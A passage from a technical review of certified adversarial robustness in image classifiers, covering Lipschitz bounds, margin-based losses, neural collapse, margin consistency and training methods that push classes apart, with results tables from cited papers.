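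Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now close to the 95% or more that Leino gives for networks without certificates. The loss at larger radii is still severe. The best network in the table certifies only 55.8% of images at a radius of 108/255, or 0.42. Distances between classes don't explain this, because Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images lie at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Some classifier therefore has a margin of at least 2.29 at each of those images. Hu and colleagues don't report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from loose certificates and how much from real fragility.

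In 2018, Huster and colleagues found that certifiable networks were underfitting. Certificates were about as weak on training images as on test images, and adding units hardly helped. The larger networks of 2026 can overfit. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without artificial images, quadrupling its size to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate by Prach and Lampert that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

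Size still helps on larger data sets. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### Sharing out the margin

If the Lipschitz constant L is fixed at 1, a network cannot increase its margins by scaling up its scores. It can only move its decision boundaries and adjust how steeply its scores rise near them. The certified radii of two images with different labels add up to at most the distance between the images, so a larger radius for one can mean a smaller radius for the other. The loss function determines how training balances them.

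For example, if two images with different labels are 0.5 apart, a network cannot certify both at a radius of 0.3. A boundary halfway between them gives each a radius of 0.25, so certified accuracy at 0.3 is 0%. A boundary 0.3 from the first image certifies that image and leaves the other with a radius of 0.2, so certified accuracy is 50%. Cross-entropy is lower for the halfway boundary, because shrinking one image's margin raises the loss more than growing the other's by the same amount lowers it.

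The hinge loss penalizes each image by the amount its logit margin falls short of √2 Lε, and is zero for images at or above that margin. In the example, the total shortfall is the same for both boundaries, so their losses are equal. Across a whole data set, increasing the margin of images that already have the target radius does not reduce the loss.

A common alternative subtracts an offset, usually √2 Lε, from the correct class's score before computing cross-entropy. It also divides all the scores by a temperature. Brau and colleagues explain that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. AOL, which uses such a loss, shows this pattern on CIFAR-10. It certifies 49.0% of images at 108/255, more than LipNeXt trained without extra images, but labels only 71.6% of clean images correctly.

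Other losses are designed to avoid enforcing margin where it isn't needed. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training raises the scores of all wrong classes by √2 Lε, so it penalises a network even for boundaries far from the image. GloRo adds just one extra score, based on the strongest competing class. With the same ReLU architecture on CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-margin training reached 63.1% clean and 38.1% certified accuracy, while GloRo reached 70.7% and 49.3%. EMMA, the loss that LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to the current runner-up class. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins already comfortably exceed the target.

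### Why attention has no global constant

None of these global certificates applies to an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind large language models and many image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as patches of an image, and represents each as a vector. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all tokens. The layer computes the weights by taking dot products between tokens and applying the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

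The dot products in attention rule out a global Lipschitz bound. Moving one token changes its dot product with another in proportion to the other token's norm, so no fixed constant holds for tokens of every norm. Softmax does not cause this, since Luo and colleagues prove that its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is 1/2.

When attention weights depend on the plain products of tokens, there is no upper limit on how fast the output can change as a token moves. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, all products with the first token are 0, so the first token gives each token a weight of 1/3 and its output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a small number h, its products with the other two become hs and −hs. The weight shifts towards s, and the output rises at a rate of (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

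Pixel values are bounded, so a finite Lipschitz constant can still exist over all valid images, and a local certificate is possible in principle, though it may be too small to be useful. Some designers replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, which makes the layer Lipschitz, but the bound worsens as the number of tokens grows. LipsFormer, another modified transformer, uses a scaled cosine instead. It also replaces layer normalisation, which magnifies small differences without limit when a token's values are nearly equal. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows the general layout of transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

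### Detecting attacks with the same inequality

A small perturbation that flips a label cannot move the image far past the decision boundary, so the altered image has a small logit margin. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to detect attacks.

Suppose the network gives label y to a clean image x and label z to the altered image x + δ. At x, the lead of y over z is at least the logit margin there. At x + δ, z leads y by at least the logit margin there. The perturbation changes the difference between the two scores by at most √2 L‖δ‖, so

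(logit margin at x) + (logit margin at x + δ) ≤ √2 L‖δ‖

A detector that rejects every input with a logit margin of at most √2 Lε catches every successful attack of size up to ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71.

With a valid global Lipschitz constant L, this detector accepts exactly the inputs whose certified radius exceeds ε, so it rejects many clean images if L is a loose bound. GloRo's extra class already works this way. Zhang and colleagues used SortNet, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, to obtain certified detection of every successful attack within the stated size.

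For ordinary pretrained networks, the detectors replace L with a local estimate computed by perturbing the incoming image. The guarantee holds only for attacks on which this estimate is large enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected every attack in the tests, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections were certified. Raising the estimate certifies more rejections but also causes the detectors to reject more clean images.

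False alarms are the main drawback. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Training the classifier adversarially reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. The method also ran on a standard vision transformer for ImageNet, which has no global Lipschitz constant. At ε = 0.1, it caught every attack in the test and rejected 3.6% of clean images, while the strongest earlier detector without a guarantee caught 89.5% and rejected 11.2%.

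## What is measured in trained networks

Even without a useful upper bound on a trained network's Lipschitz constant L, researchers can measure where the features lie, how far an attack moves them, and whether images with large logit margins also have large input margins. If an attack's perturbation δ moves a feature vector by a distance d, then L is at least d/‖δ‖. These measurements don't certify any image, but researchers can use them to test whether networks with well-separated classes are robust.

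### Robustness while the classes collapse

Papyan and colleagues support their claim that neural collapse improves robustness with one experiment and one argument. In the experiment, they took 100 test images for each of 21 combinations of network and data set and ran DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the image and averaged the results for each combination. The median rise in this average was 0.025 between the first pass through the data without training errors and the last pass. The mean rise was 0.245, almost ten times the median, so a few combinations must have improved far more than the rest.

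A rise of 0.025 is small compared with the usual attacks. Papyan and colleagues standardised the pixel values, which gives a CIFAR-10 image a typical ℓ2 length of about 55. The rise corresponds to a length of about 1.4, or roughly 0.35 when colour values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. So a network could improve this much during collapse and still fail against every attack of that size.

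The networks became harder to fool while their classes were collapsing, but this timing is the only evidence linking the improvement to collapse. The learning rate also dropped twice during training, and the experiment had no comparison network that trained equally long without collapsing. DeepFool gives only upper estimates of the input margin.

The argument concerns the last layer. A matrix whose rows form a simplex arrangement stretches every direction it acts on by the same factor, so it does not magnify some errors in the features much more than others. The argument does not establish how large those errors are when they reach the last layer, which depends on the feature map. Two years later, *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (Han, 2022), written by one of the original paper's three authors, still listed using collapse to predict robustness as future work.

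### Where attacks send the features

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, examined the features of attacked images. They trained two convolutional networks, a VGG and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for neural collapse to occur. They attacked the training images using ten gradient steps, with perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

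On clean training images, the networks with standard training approached a simplex arrangement, in which any two of the ten class centres are 96.4 degrees apart. The attack lowered their accuracy on the same images to 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by true class, the features formed neither tight clusters nor a simplex.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 in each pixel value hardly changed the collapse, even though its ℓ2 length is about 1.74, the same as that of the longest permitted attack. The feature map is therefore very sensitive in a few directions, which an attacker can find by following the gradient but random noise almost always misses. The Lipschitz constant L bounds sensitivity in every direction, so stability under random noise is not evidence that L is small.

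Su and colleagues grouped the attacked features by the label the network predicted and found that the average for each predicted class pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean centre of that class, though the lengths of these averages varied. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack does not require it, because the attack only raises the loss for the true label and could succeed by moving the features anywhere outside the true class's region.

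A second attack aimed to have images of class 1 classified as class 2, images of class 2 as class 3, and so on. It succeeded on every image. The averages of the attacked classes again pointed towards the corners of the original simplex, with unequal lengths and more spread around them.

These leaps give a rough lower bound on L. If we rescale the features so that the ten class centres are at distance 1 from their common average, any two centres are 1.49 apart. If a perturbation of size 8/255 moves a feature vector from one centre to another, L is at least 1.49/0.0314, or about 47. Certifying 8/255 at full collapse requires L below 23.8, and the distances between CIFAR-10 images would allow an L as low as 7. The figure of 47 is approximate because the lengths are unequal, but it shows that these networks fail because L is at least roughly twice the limit for certification, even though the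 classes are as well separated as geometry allows.

Su and colleagues also trained the same architectures adversarially, until the networks labelled every training image correctly both with and without the attack. The clean features collapsed to a simplex, and so did the attacked features, with somewhat more spread. By the end of training, the two simplices coincided, so the attack could no longer move the class averages away from their corners. Assigning each attacked training image to the nearest class centre gave the right label.

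Networks trained with TRADES, another method for training robust networks, are robust without forming a collapsed simplex. The TRADES loss adds the cross-entropy on the clean image to a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. Training drove both terms towards zero, but the measures of collapse stayed about ten times as high as after adversarial training. Standard networks do collapse but are not robust, so collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

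### Early layers

Su and colleagues also computed class centres in the earlier layers of the standard networks and assigned each image to the nearest centre. In early layers, this rule labelled about 40% of adversarial examples correctly, on both training and test images, whereas the whole network labelled none of the attacked training images correctly. Clean and attacked images were about equally clustered in these layers, and their clustering differed only deeper in the network.

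We would expect this if the perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, because an early feature map has had fewer layers in which to stretch it. However, the attack targeted the output of the whole network. An attack on the early-layer rule itself would probably do better, so 40% is a generous estimate of that rule's robustness. Su and colleagues also caution against comparing it directly with the corresponding figures for adversarially trained networks, where the attack targeted a different network.

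### Collapse on new images

The simplices described so far were all measured on training images. Su and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding by Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran that the features of test images do not collapse, and found that they are even further from collapse after adversarial training. In robust networks, the features of attacked test images did not form a simplex at all. Su and colleagues attribute this to the networks' accuracy on attacked images, which was below 40% on the test set but 100% on the training set.

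Test errors alone rule out full collapse, because the nearest-centre rule can mislabel an image only if its features lie at least half the separation Δ from their own class centre.

The predictions of Papyan and colleagues' networks nearly match the nearest-centre rule even on test images, and the disagreement fell towards zero during training. Final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 88.7% and 91.2%, so roughly 9% to 11% of the test images must lie at least as far from their own class's centre as from another's. On ImageNet the share is between 36% and 50%.

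A bound that sets the spread ρ or the repaired theorem's alignment angle to zero therefore applies only to the training set. If ρ has to cover all test images, a single test error of this kind makes the certificate (Δ − 2ρ)/(2L) vacuous, though it can still be useful for individual images.

Collapse is often incomplete on the training images too. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, note that practical networks typically do not reach exact collapse, for instance because the deep layers cannot reshape their input arbitrarily. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) examines a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of birds and of celebrities, and the language model BERT trained on online comments and pairs of sentences. It reports no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four data sets within the standard number of training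 steps. The 400 training passes that Su and colleagues used are therefore a favourable case for any theorem that assumes collapse.

### Smaller simplices in more robust networks

Adversarial training can shrink the simplex while preserving its shape. In *Prevalence of simplex compression in adversarial deep neural networks*, Cao, Chen and Liu (2025) found across a wide range of models and data sets that the simplex shrinks more when the training perturbations are larger. They also give a theoretical explanation.

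Networks trained against stronger attacks have their classes closer together, so distance between classes alone can't explain their robustness. This is consistent with the certificate, because Δ/L can grow even as Δ shrinks.

If a standard network has full collapse and class centres 10 apart, and an attack of size 8/255 can move features from one centre to another, then L is at least about 319 and the guaranteed radius Δ/(2L) is at most 4/255. If adversarial training lowered L to 16 and left the centres 2 apart, the guaranteed radius would be 0.0625, or about 16/255. That is at least about four times as large, even though the separation has fallen to a fifth.

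With an L this low, the simplex could not have kept its size. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so with L = 16 and full collapse, the closest class centres can be at most 3.4 apart. Any training method that lowers L far enough must therefore shrink the simplex, though this bound does not determine by how much.

Compression alone doesn't show that Δ/L has increased, because rescaling the features also shrinks the simplex but leaves Δ/L unchanged. Distinguishing rescaling from a real gain requires measuring or estimating the Lipschitz constant L. The abstract by Cao and colleagues describes the size of the simplex but does not mention L.

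The experiments by Su and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence because they measure angles, which do not depend on scale. The attack rotated the class averages by nearly the full angle between two classes in standard networks, but barely rotated them after adversarial training. The features therefore moved much less relative to the separation between classes. These results do not measure Δ/L, because averages can hide movements of individual images that cancel out, and an attack gives only a lower bound on the largest movement.

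### Ranking images by logit margin

Ngnawé and colleagues compare individual images within one network, rather than whole classes as the studies of collapse do. They ask whether images with larger logit margins also have larger input margins, and call a network *margin-consistent* if ranking the images by either margin gives the same order. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every attack size ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the images with an input margin of at most ε from the rest.

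The tests covered 19 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, most of them from the public leaderboard. The input margins of the 10,000 test images were estimated with FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest point with a different label and has no size limit. These estimates are upper bounds on the true margins, but they appear to be accurate. The share of images that were classified correctly and had an estimated margin above 8/255 differed from the robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

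Kendall's rank correlation τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of image pairs in the same order. On CIFAR-10, τ was between 0.68 and 0.82 for 17 of the 19 networks, so the logit margin ordered 84% to 91% of pairs correctly. On CIFAR-100, τ was between 0.74 and 0.85 for all 13 networks. It was between 0.66 and 0.80 for networks trained against ℓ2 attacks, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for five ImageNet networks.

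Two CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, with τ at 0.28 and 0.43. Both came from training methods designed to enlarge the input margins directly. The method behind the lower value reached τ = 0.66 in its ℓ2 version, so such training doesn't always produce a poor ranking. The exceptions were not especially fragile. The network with τ = 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, higher than the 51.1% of the network with the best ranking. Across all the networks, the quality of the ranking did not depend on robust accuracy.

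A good ranking lets us find fragile images with little computation, since a logit margin takes one forward pass and an attack takes many. Ngnawé and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of the images with an input margin of at most 8/255. Doing so also wrongly flags between 13% and 33% of the robust images for the 17 consistent CIFAR-10 networks, and about 83% for the two exceptions, which makes the test nearly useless for those two. With a consistent network, attacking 500 images is enough to choose a threshold that predicts robust accuracy on the whole test set quite accurately.

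Using the exact feature margin instead of the logit margin raised τ by at most 0.04, and by less on CIFAR-100, so unequal distances between the weight vectors are not the main reason τ is below 1. Most of the remaining disagreement must come from the feature map or the estimates of the input margin.

For the two exceptions, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict an image's input margin from its feature vector, using 5,000 training images with known estimates. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62. The feature vectors therefore contain information about the input margin that the distance to the nearest boundary does not, possibly because the feature map stretches some regions more than others and a feature vector's position helps identify the image's region.

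Full collapse would make any such ranking impossible, because all images of a class would have the same feature vector and the same logit margin even though their input margins differ. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that the small deviations from the class centre carry the information. They measured margin consistency on test images, which is possible because the features of those images don't collapse. The same lack of collapse weakens one kind of guarantee.

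### Sensitivity differs between networks

The thresholds vary widely. In one CIFAR-10 network, a logit margin of 1.2 was enough to pass the test at 8/255, while another required a margin of 11.0. The table shows four of the networks, all ResNet-18s.

| Training | Logit threshold for 8/255 | Robust accuracy (%) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 11.04 | 36.9 | 0.75 |
| TRADES | 4.11 | 42.2 | 0.74 |
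| Extra images from a generative model | 2.83 | 55.5 | 0.74 |
| Training for larger perturbations | 1.20 | 51.1 | 0.82 |

An image with a logit margin of 5 counts as fragile in the first network and as robust in the other three. The threshold is a rough measure of sensitivity because it is the logit margin that corresponds to an input margin of 8/255. By this measure, the first network is about nine times as sensitive as the last.

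Of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks with a reported threshold, the six with thresholds above 4 all had robust accuracy below 50%, and the other eleven were all above 50%. The networks whose scores were most spread out for a given input margin were therefore less robust. This is consistent with the view that separation matters only relative to sensitivity, but does not prove it, because the networks also differ in training data and loss function, and the loss affects the scale of the scores.

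### What rank correlation shows about the bound

A small Lipschitz constant does not imply margin consistency. Suppose the gap between the two highest scores can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance. Image A has an input margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 0.4, and image B has an input margin of 0.10 and a logit margin of 0.2. Both are possible, because a logit margin can be at most 10 times the input margin. Dividing the logit margins by 10 gives certified radii of 0.04 for A and 0.02 for B. These certificates are valid, but they rank the two images in the wrong order.

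Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the ranking works when the feature map is locally close to an isometry, up to scale. Such a map stretches distances by about the same factor around every image, at least in the direction of the decision boundary, so the input margin is proportional to the feature margin. In support, they found that images with larger input margins were also further in feature space from their nearest adversarial example, and that this feature distance rose with the logit margin.

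*Isometric representations in neural networks improve robustness* reports that adding a training condition that preserves distances improved robustness on MNIST, though not to the level of the best methods. A strong version of the condition lowered accuracy. The paper suggests a smaller Lipschitz constant as one explanation for the improved robustness, but notes that the constant of an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy is unclear.

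A high τ therefore means that stretching varies little enough from image to image to preserve most of the order of the margins. It doesn't measure how large the stretching is. If all the input margins in a network were a hundred times smaller, τ would be the same, but the network would have almost no robustness. τ also gives no upper bound on L, because the typical stretching towards the nearest boundary may be far below the largest stretching anywhere.

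The correlation also does not guarantee anything about an individual image. With τ = 0.8, one pair of images in ten is still in the wrong order, and even a carefully chosen threshold misses 5% of the fragile images. The networks in the study also had adversarial or similar robust training. Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that input margins are a meaningful score for networks in which every image is fragile, as in the standard networks that Su and colleagues attacked.

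*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for perturbed images in general, across a broader set of 48 convolutional networks and 36 transformers. Most images whose labels flipped under perturbation had small margins. In the convolutional networks, how far a perturbation moved the scores was almost unrelated to the margin, with a rank correlation of −0.02. When the movement doesn't depend on the margin, images with small margins are the most likely to flip.

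The same paper turns this into a statistical certificate that limits the share of images that both pass the test and flip. With the limit at 5%, it certified 23.2% of the images, and only 0.02% of all images were certified but flipped. The limit applies to the images as a group, so unlike a certificate that divides a margin by L, it does not give a radius within which a particular image is safe.

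## Training methods that push classes apart

We can test whether class separation causes robustness more directly by adding a loss that pushes the classes apart and seeing whether input margins grow. Comparing networks that are already trained can't show this, because they also differ in training data, loss and sensitivity. To interpret the result, we need to know whether the classes moved apart, whether the Lipschitz constant L also changed, and whether the attack was strong enough to find small perturbations that flip the label.

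### Separating clean images

Pang, Du and Zhu proved in 2018 how far apart class centres can lie, and they also built a classifier that fixes the centres in the best arrangement, a simplex. They trained the feature map to send each image close to the centre of its class. In 2019, Mustafa and colleagues pushed classes apart in a network's hidden layers. Both groups hoped that the geometry of the features would make the classifier robust.

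Tests of such defences were often too weak. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, noted that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to be wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had called for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen was a later loss by Pang and colleagues that pulls features towards fixed, maximally separated centres.

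No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a good score against it is useful evidence but doesn't replace testing with an attack tailored to the defence.

A defence can look robust because it masks its gradients, meaning that they no longer lead an attacker to the decision boundary. For example, the steep one-dimensional ramp with its boundary at 0.98 is flat around the input +1. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient attack never moves from +1 and fails to reach the boundary, which is only 0.02 away. A loss that drives features to fixed centres could create similar flat regions around the training images.

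The largest recent claim for separation without adversarial training concerns 3D objects rather than photographs. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies point clouds, which are lists of points on an object's surface. It sets the last layer's weight vectors to a simplex arrangement, which can rotate during training but can't change shape, and trains the features to line up with it. Average accuracy under five published attacks rose from 27.2% to 80.9% for one network and from 39.5% to 78.8% for another. In the second network, the simplex layer alone accounted for nearly all of the gain.

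The improvement may be real, but masked gradients could explain much of it. Under one gradient attack, the second network's accuracy rose from 1.6% to 80.2%, about 7 points below its accuracy on clean objects. Under two attacks that preserve an object's shape, its accuracy was only 55.3% and 53.0%, so the result depends heavily on the attack. The main experiments use published attacks rather than one designed for the new training method. They measure how well the classes cluster but not L.

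### Blocks instead of a simplex

In *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) divide the features into equal blocks, one for each class, and penalise activity outside the block for the image's class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features, and the penalty pushes the remaining twelve towards zero for every image. If the penalty works perfectly, the feature vectors of different classes are perpendicular. They argue that perturbations then fall mostly into unused directions, whereas a simplex spreads information about every class over all the features.

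With a hundred classes, simplex and orthogonal arrangements give nearly the same certificate, because classes in a simplex are barely more than 90 degrees apart. Aligning the classes with particular coordinates also can't enlarge the input margin by itself, because rotating all the feature and weight vectors together changes neither the predictions nor the Lipschitz constant.

Samanta and colleagues prove a "certified robustness" result, but for perturbations of the features. The certified distance is the ordinary feature margin for the case where the rival class scores zero. A guarantee for images would require dividing that distance by L, which they do not measure.

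CCAR separated the classes more than ordinary training did. On CIFAR-100, its Fisher ratio, which is the variance between classes divided by the variance within them, was 2.44, compared with 0.77 for ordinary training. But in tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the CCAR network did better than the ordinary one only under random noise and a single-step attack, and did no better under a 20-step gradient attack. The paper reports no results for AutoAttack or for an attack tailored to the method.

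Even the gain under the weaker attack has another possible explanation. Samanta and colleagues trained the networks for these tests with 40% of the labels randomly wrong. At that noise level, a linear classifier trained on CCAR's features labelled 80.5% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.2% for ordinary features. The CCAR network was therefore probably more accurate before the attack began. The method's clearest benefit is resistance to wrong labels. With 90% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, a linear classifier reached 74.2% accuracy on CCAR's features and 52.7% on ordinary ones.

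### Separating attacked images

Other methods apply the separation loss to attacked images. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) build on supervised contrastive training, which groups features by class. During training, their attack perturbs an image to move its features away from its own class and towards others. They then train the feature map to bring the perturbed image's features back to those of clean images in its class. Finally, they freeze the feature map and train only the last layer adversarially.

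The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Separation is the smallest feature distance between a test image and a training image from another class, measured as a sum of absolute differences. Sensitivity is the largest change in the network's output per unit of input change that a search found within 8/255 of the test images.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Separation, clean | Separation, attacked | Sensitivity |
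|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.87 | 0 | 1.36 | 0.94 | 0.0319 |
| Contrastive, clean images only | 93.44 | 0.02 | 3.55 | 1.45 | 0.2069 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.77 | 38.15 | 0.97 | 1.48 | 0.0089 |
| Adversarial Feature Alignment | 91.01 | 52.05 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 0.0036 |

Only the two networks with low sensitivity have any real robustness. The second and fourth rows have almost the same separation on clean images, but the second network has practically no robustness, while the fourth withstands attacks on half of the images. Clean contrastive training produced 2.6 times the separation of cross-entropy, but also 6.5 times the measured sensitivity. Standard adversarial training produced the smallest clean separation in the table, yet its network is far more robust than the first two.

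These numbers don't give the certificate's ratio, because the sensitivity is for the network's output, not its features, and is only a lower estimate. The feature distances also wouldn't support a useful worst-case guarantee. With Adversarial Feature Alignment, the largest distance within a class was 18.1, nearly five times the smallest distance between classes.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues added the clean contrastive loss to adversarial training with cross-entropy. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 41.4%, compared with 49.2% for standard adversarial training and 57.8% for Adversarial Feature Alignment. The training schedules differed, but the results provide no evidence that separating clean images helps a network that already trains on attacked ones.

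The pattern is less consistent on CIFAR-100. Adversarial Feature Alignment reached 19.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 14.6% for standard adversarial training, but its sensitivity was higher (0.062 against 0.049). Its separation was slightly smaller on clean images and larger on attacked ones. Lower sensitivity, as Park and colleagues measured it, therefore can't explain every gain in the paper.

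The size of the gains also depends on the baselines. *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the same architecture, data sets and attack size. Under AutoAttack, it reports 49.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, about 9 points more than Park and colleagues report. On CIFAR-100, it reports 24.6% for standard adversarial training, higher than Adversarial Feature Alignment's 19.0%. Much of the apparent benefit could come from comparison with weakly trained networks.

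Park and colleagues ran one comparison with a strong recipe, which trains a larger network on the original images plus a million generated ones. Adding their loss raised clean accuracy from 90.9% to 91.8% but barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 63.1% to 62.9%.

They also tried an adaptive attack that, like the attack used in training, moves the features towards wrong classes. It left 29.0% of the test images misclassified, compared with 42.2% for an ordinary gradient attack and 48.0% for AutoAttack. An attacker who knows the defence would use the strongest of these, so the adaptive attack's failure is not evidence of robustness. Accuracy also rose slightly when the ordinary attack took more steps. That can be a sign of masked gradients, because extra steps should not normally weaken an attack.

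### A correction that only rescales

The method of Singh and colleagues aims to remove whatever an attacked image has in common with its nearest neighbour from another class. During training, it finds the neighbour whose output vector z* is closest to the image's own output vector z. It then replaces z with

z − λ (z · z* / ‖z‖²) z

where λ sets the strength of the correction. This formula does not remove the part of z that points along z*. It subtracts a multiple of z from z, so the result still points along the original line.

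For example, let z = (3, 1), z* = (2, 2) and λ = 1. The formula gives (0.6, 0.2), which is z multiplied by 0.2. Removing the part along z* would give (1, −1), which is perpendicular to z*. The paper's theory treats z as the list of class scores, and multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class.

The experiments use λ = 0.001. If z and z* are similar, the correction lowers the scores by only about 0.1%, which seems too small to separate the classes. As λ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack stayed between 54.1% and 54.8%.

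Singh and colleagues claim that the correction lowers the Lipschitz constant of the last layer. Even if it did, rescaling the scores would not make the network more robust. The Lipschitz constant of the feature map could affect robustness, but they do not measure it.

They measured separation on attacked images from ten CIFAR-100 classes. With the correction, the Fisher ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.46 and the silhouette score rose from −0.008 to 0.009. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when images lie closer to their own class than to the nearest other class. Both silhouette scores are close to zero, so the classes still overlapped heavily.

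Results under AutoAttack were mixed. The method builds on MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. On CIFAR-10 it reached 49.1% accuracy, above MART's 47.5%, but TRADES reached 49.4% and squeeze training 50.5%. On CIFAR-100 it had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 26.3%, against 25.8% for the runner-up. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, it reached 51.3%, below TRADES at 52.9%. The paper reports no attack tailored to the method.

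### Rare classes

Pushing classes apart should matter more when some classes have few training images, because common classes can then dominate training and leave the weight vectors of rare classes close together. If two unit-length weight vectors are only 40 degrees apart, half the distance between them is 0.34. Moving them to 90 degrees apart would roughly double that to 0.71. On balanced data, the vectors already tend to be far apart, so much less improvement is possible.

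*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) tests this idea and justifies it partly with the flawed theorem about equally spaced classes. The paper uses a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Its method adds two penalties to adversarial training. The geometric penalty pushes the last layer's weight vectors towards a simplex arrangement. The manifold penalty keeps the training attack close to plausible features for the image's true class. A small generator network for each class, trained beforehand on clean features, defines which features are plausible.

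The table gives the results of adding each penalty alone and then both together. "Balanced" means that every class counts equally, however many test images it has.

| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack, balanced (%) | AutoAttack, rare classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base adversarial training | 56.1 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Manifold penalty | 56.3 | 27.6 | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Geometric penalty | 56.5 | 28.6 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
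| Both | 62.3 | 34.6 | 27.4 | 20.0 |

The geometric penalty alone raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 points, and the manifold penalty alone raises it by 1.7. Together they raise it by 8.7 points, almost twice the sum of their separate gains. The interaction is even stronger for clean accuracy, which each penalty alone barely changes but the two together raise by 6.2 points. Xian and colleagues give no specific explanation for this interaction, so we can't credit the whole gain to separation.

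The exact figures are also uncertain. Another table in the paper gives 31.5% instead of 34.6% for the full method on the same data set, imbalance and attack. The 3.1-point difference is larger than the gain from the geometric penalty alone. The best competing method is also lower in that table, at 28.1% instead of 31.5%, so the full method still leads by about 3 points. In a third table, the full method's accuracy ranges from 32.4% to 37.6%, depending on how many steps the training attack uses to estimate the distance to plausible features.

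Xian and colleagues measured separation by the smallest angle between weight vectors. This angle increased with a stronger geometric penalty, and so did accuracy on rare classes. But they don't report L or the angle between features and the weight vectors of their classes, and the certificate depends on both. They tested with AutoAttack but not with an attack tailored to the method.

A tailored attack would be useful here because the manifold penalty restricts the attack used in training, while a real attacker can move the features anywhere a permitted change to the image allows. A second theorem in the paper is meant to show that the restriction does little harm when the penalty is strong, but the proof adds the penalty to the loss, whereas the method subtracts it.

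With the minus sign, the theorem can fail. Suppose one perturbation raises the loss to 10 but moves the features a distance of 1 away from anything plausible, while all others leave the loss at 0 and the features plausible. With a penalty weight of 100, the first perturbation scores 10 − 100 = −90 and the others score 0. The training attack therefore selects a harmless perturbation, and the training loss is 0. The true worst-case loss is still 10, and increasing the weight does not reduce the difference.

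### Other explanations for the gains

The experiments differ in what they measured and how strongly they attacked:

| Method | Was separation measured? | Was L measured? | Strongest relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
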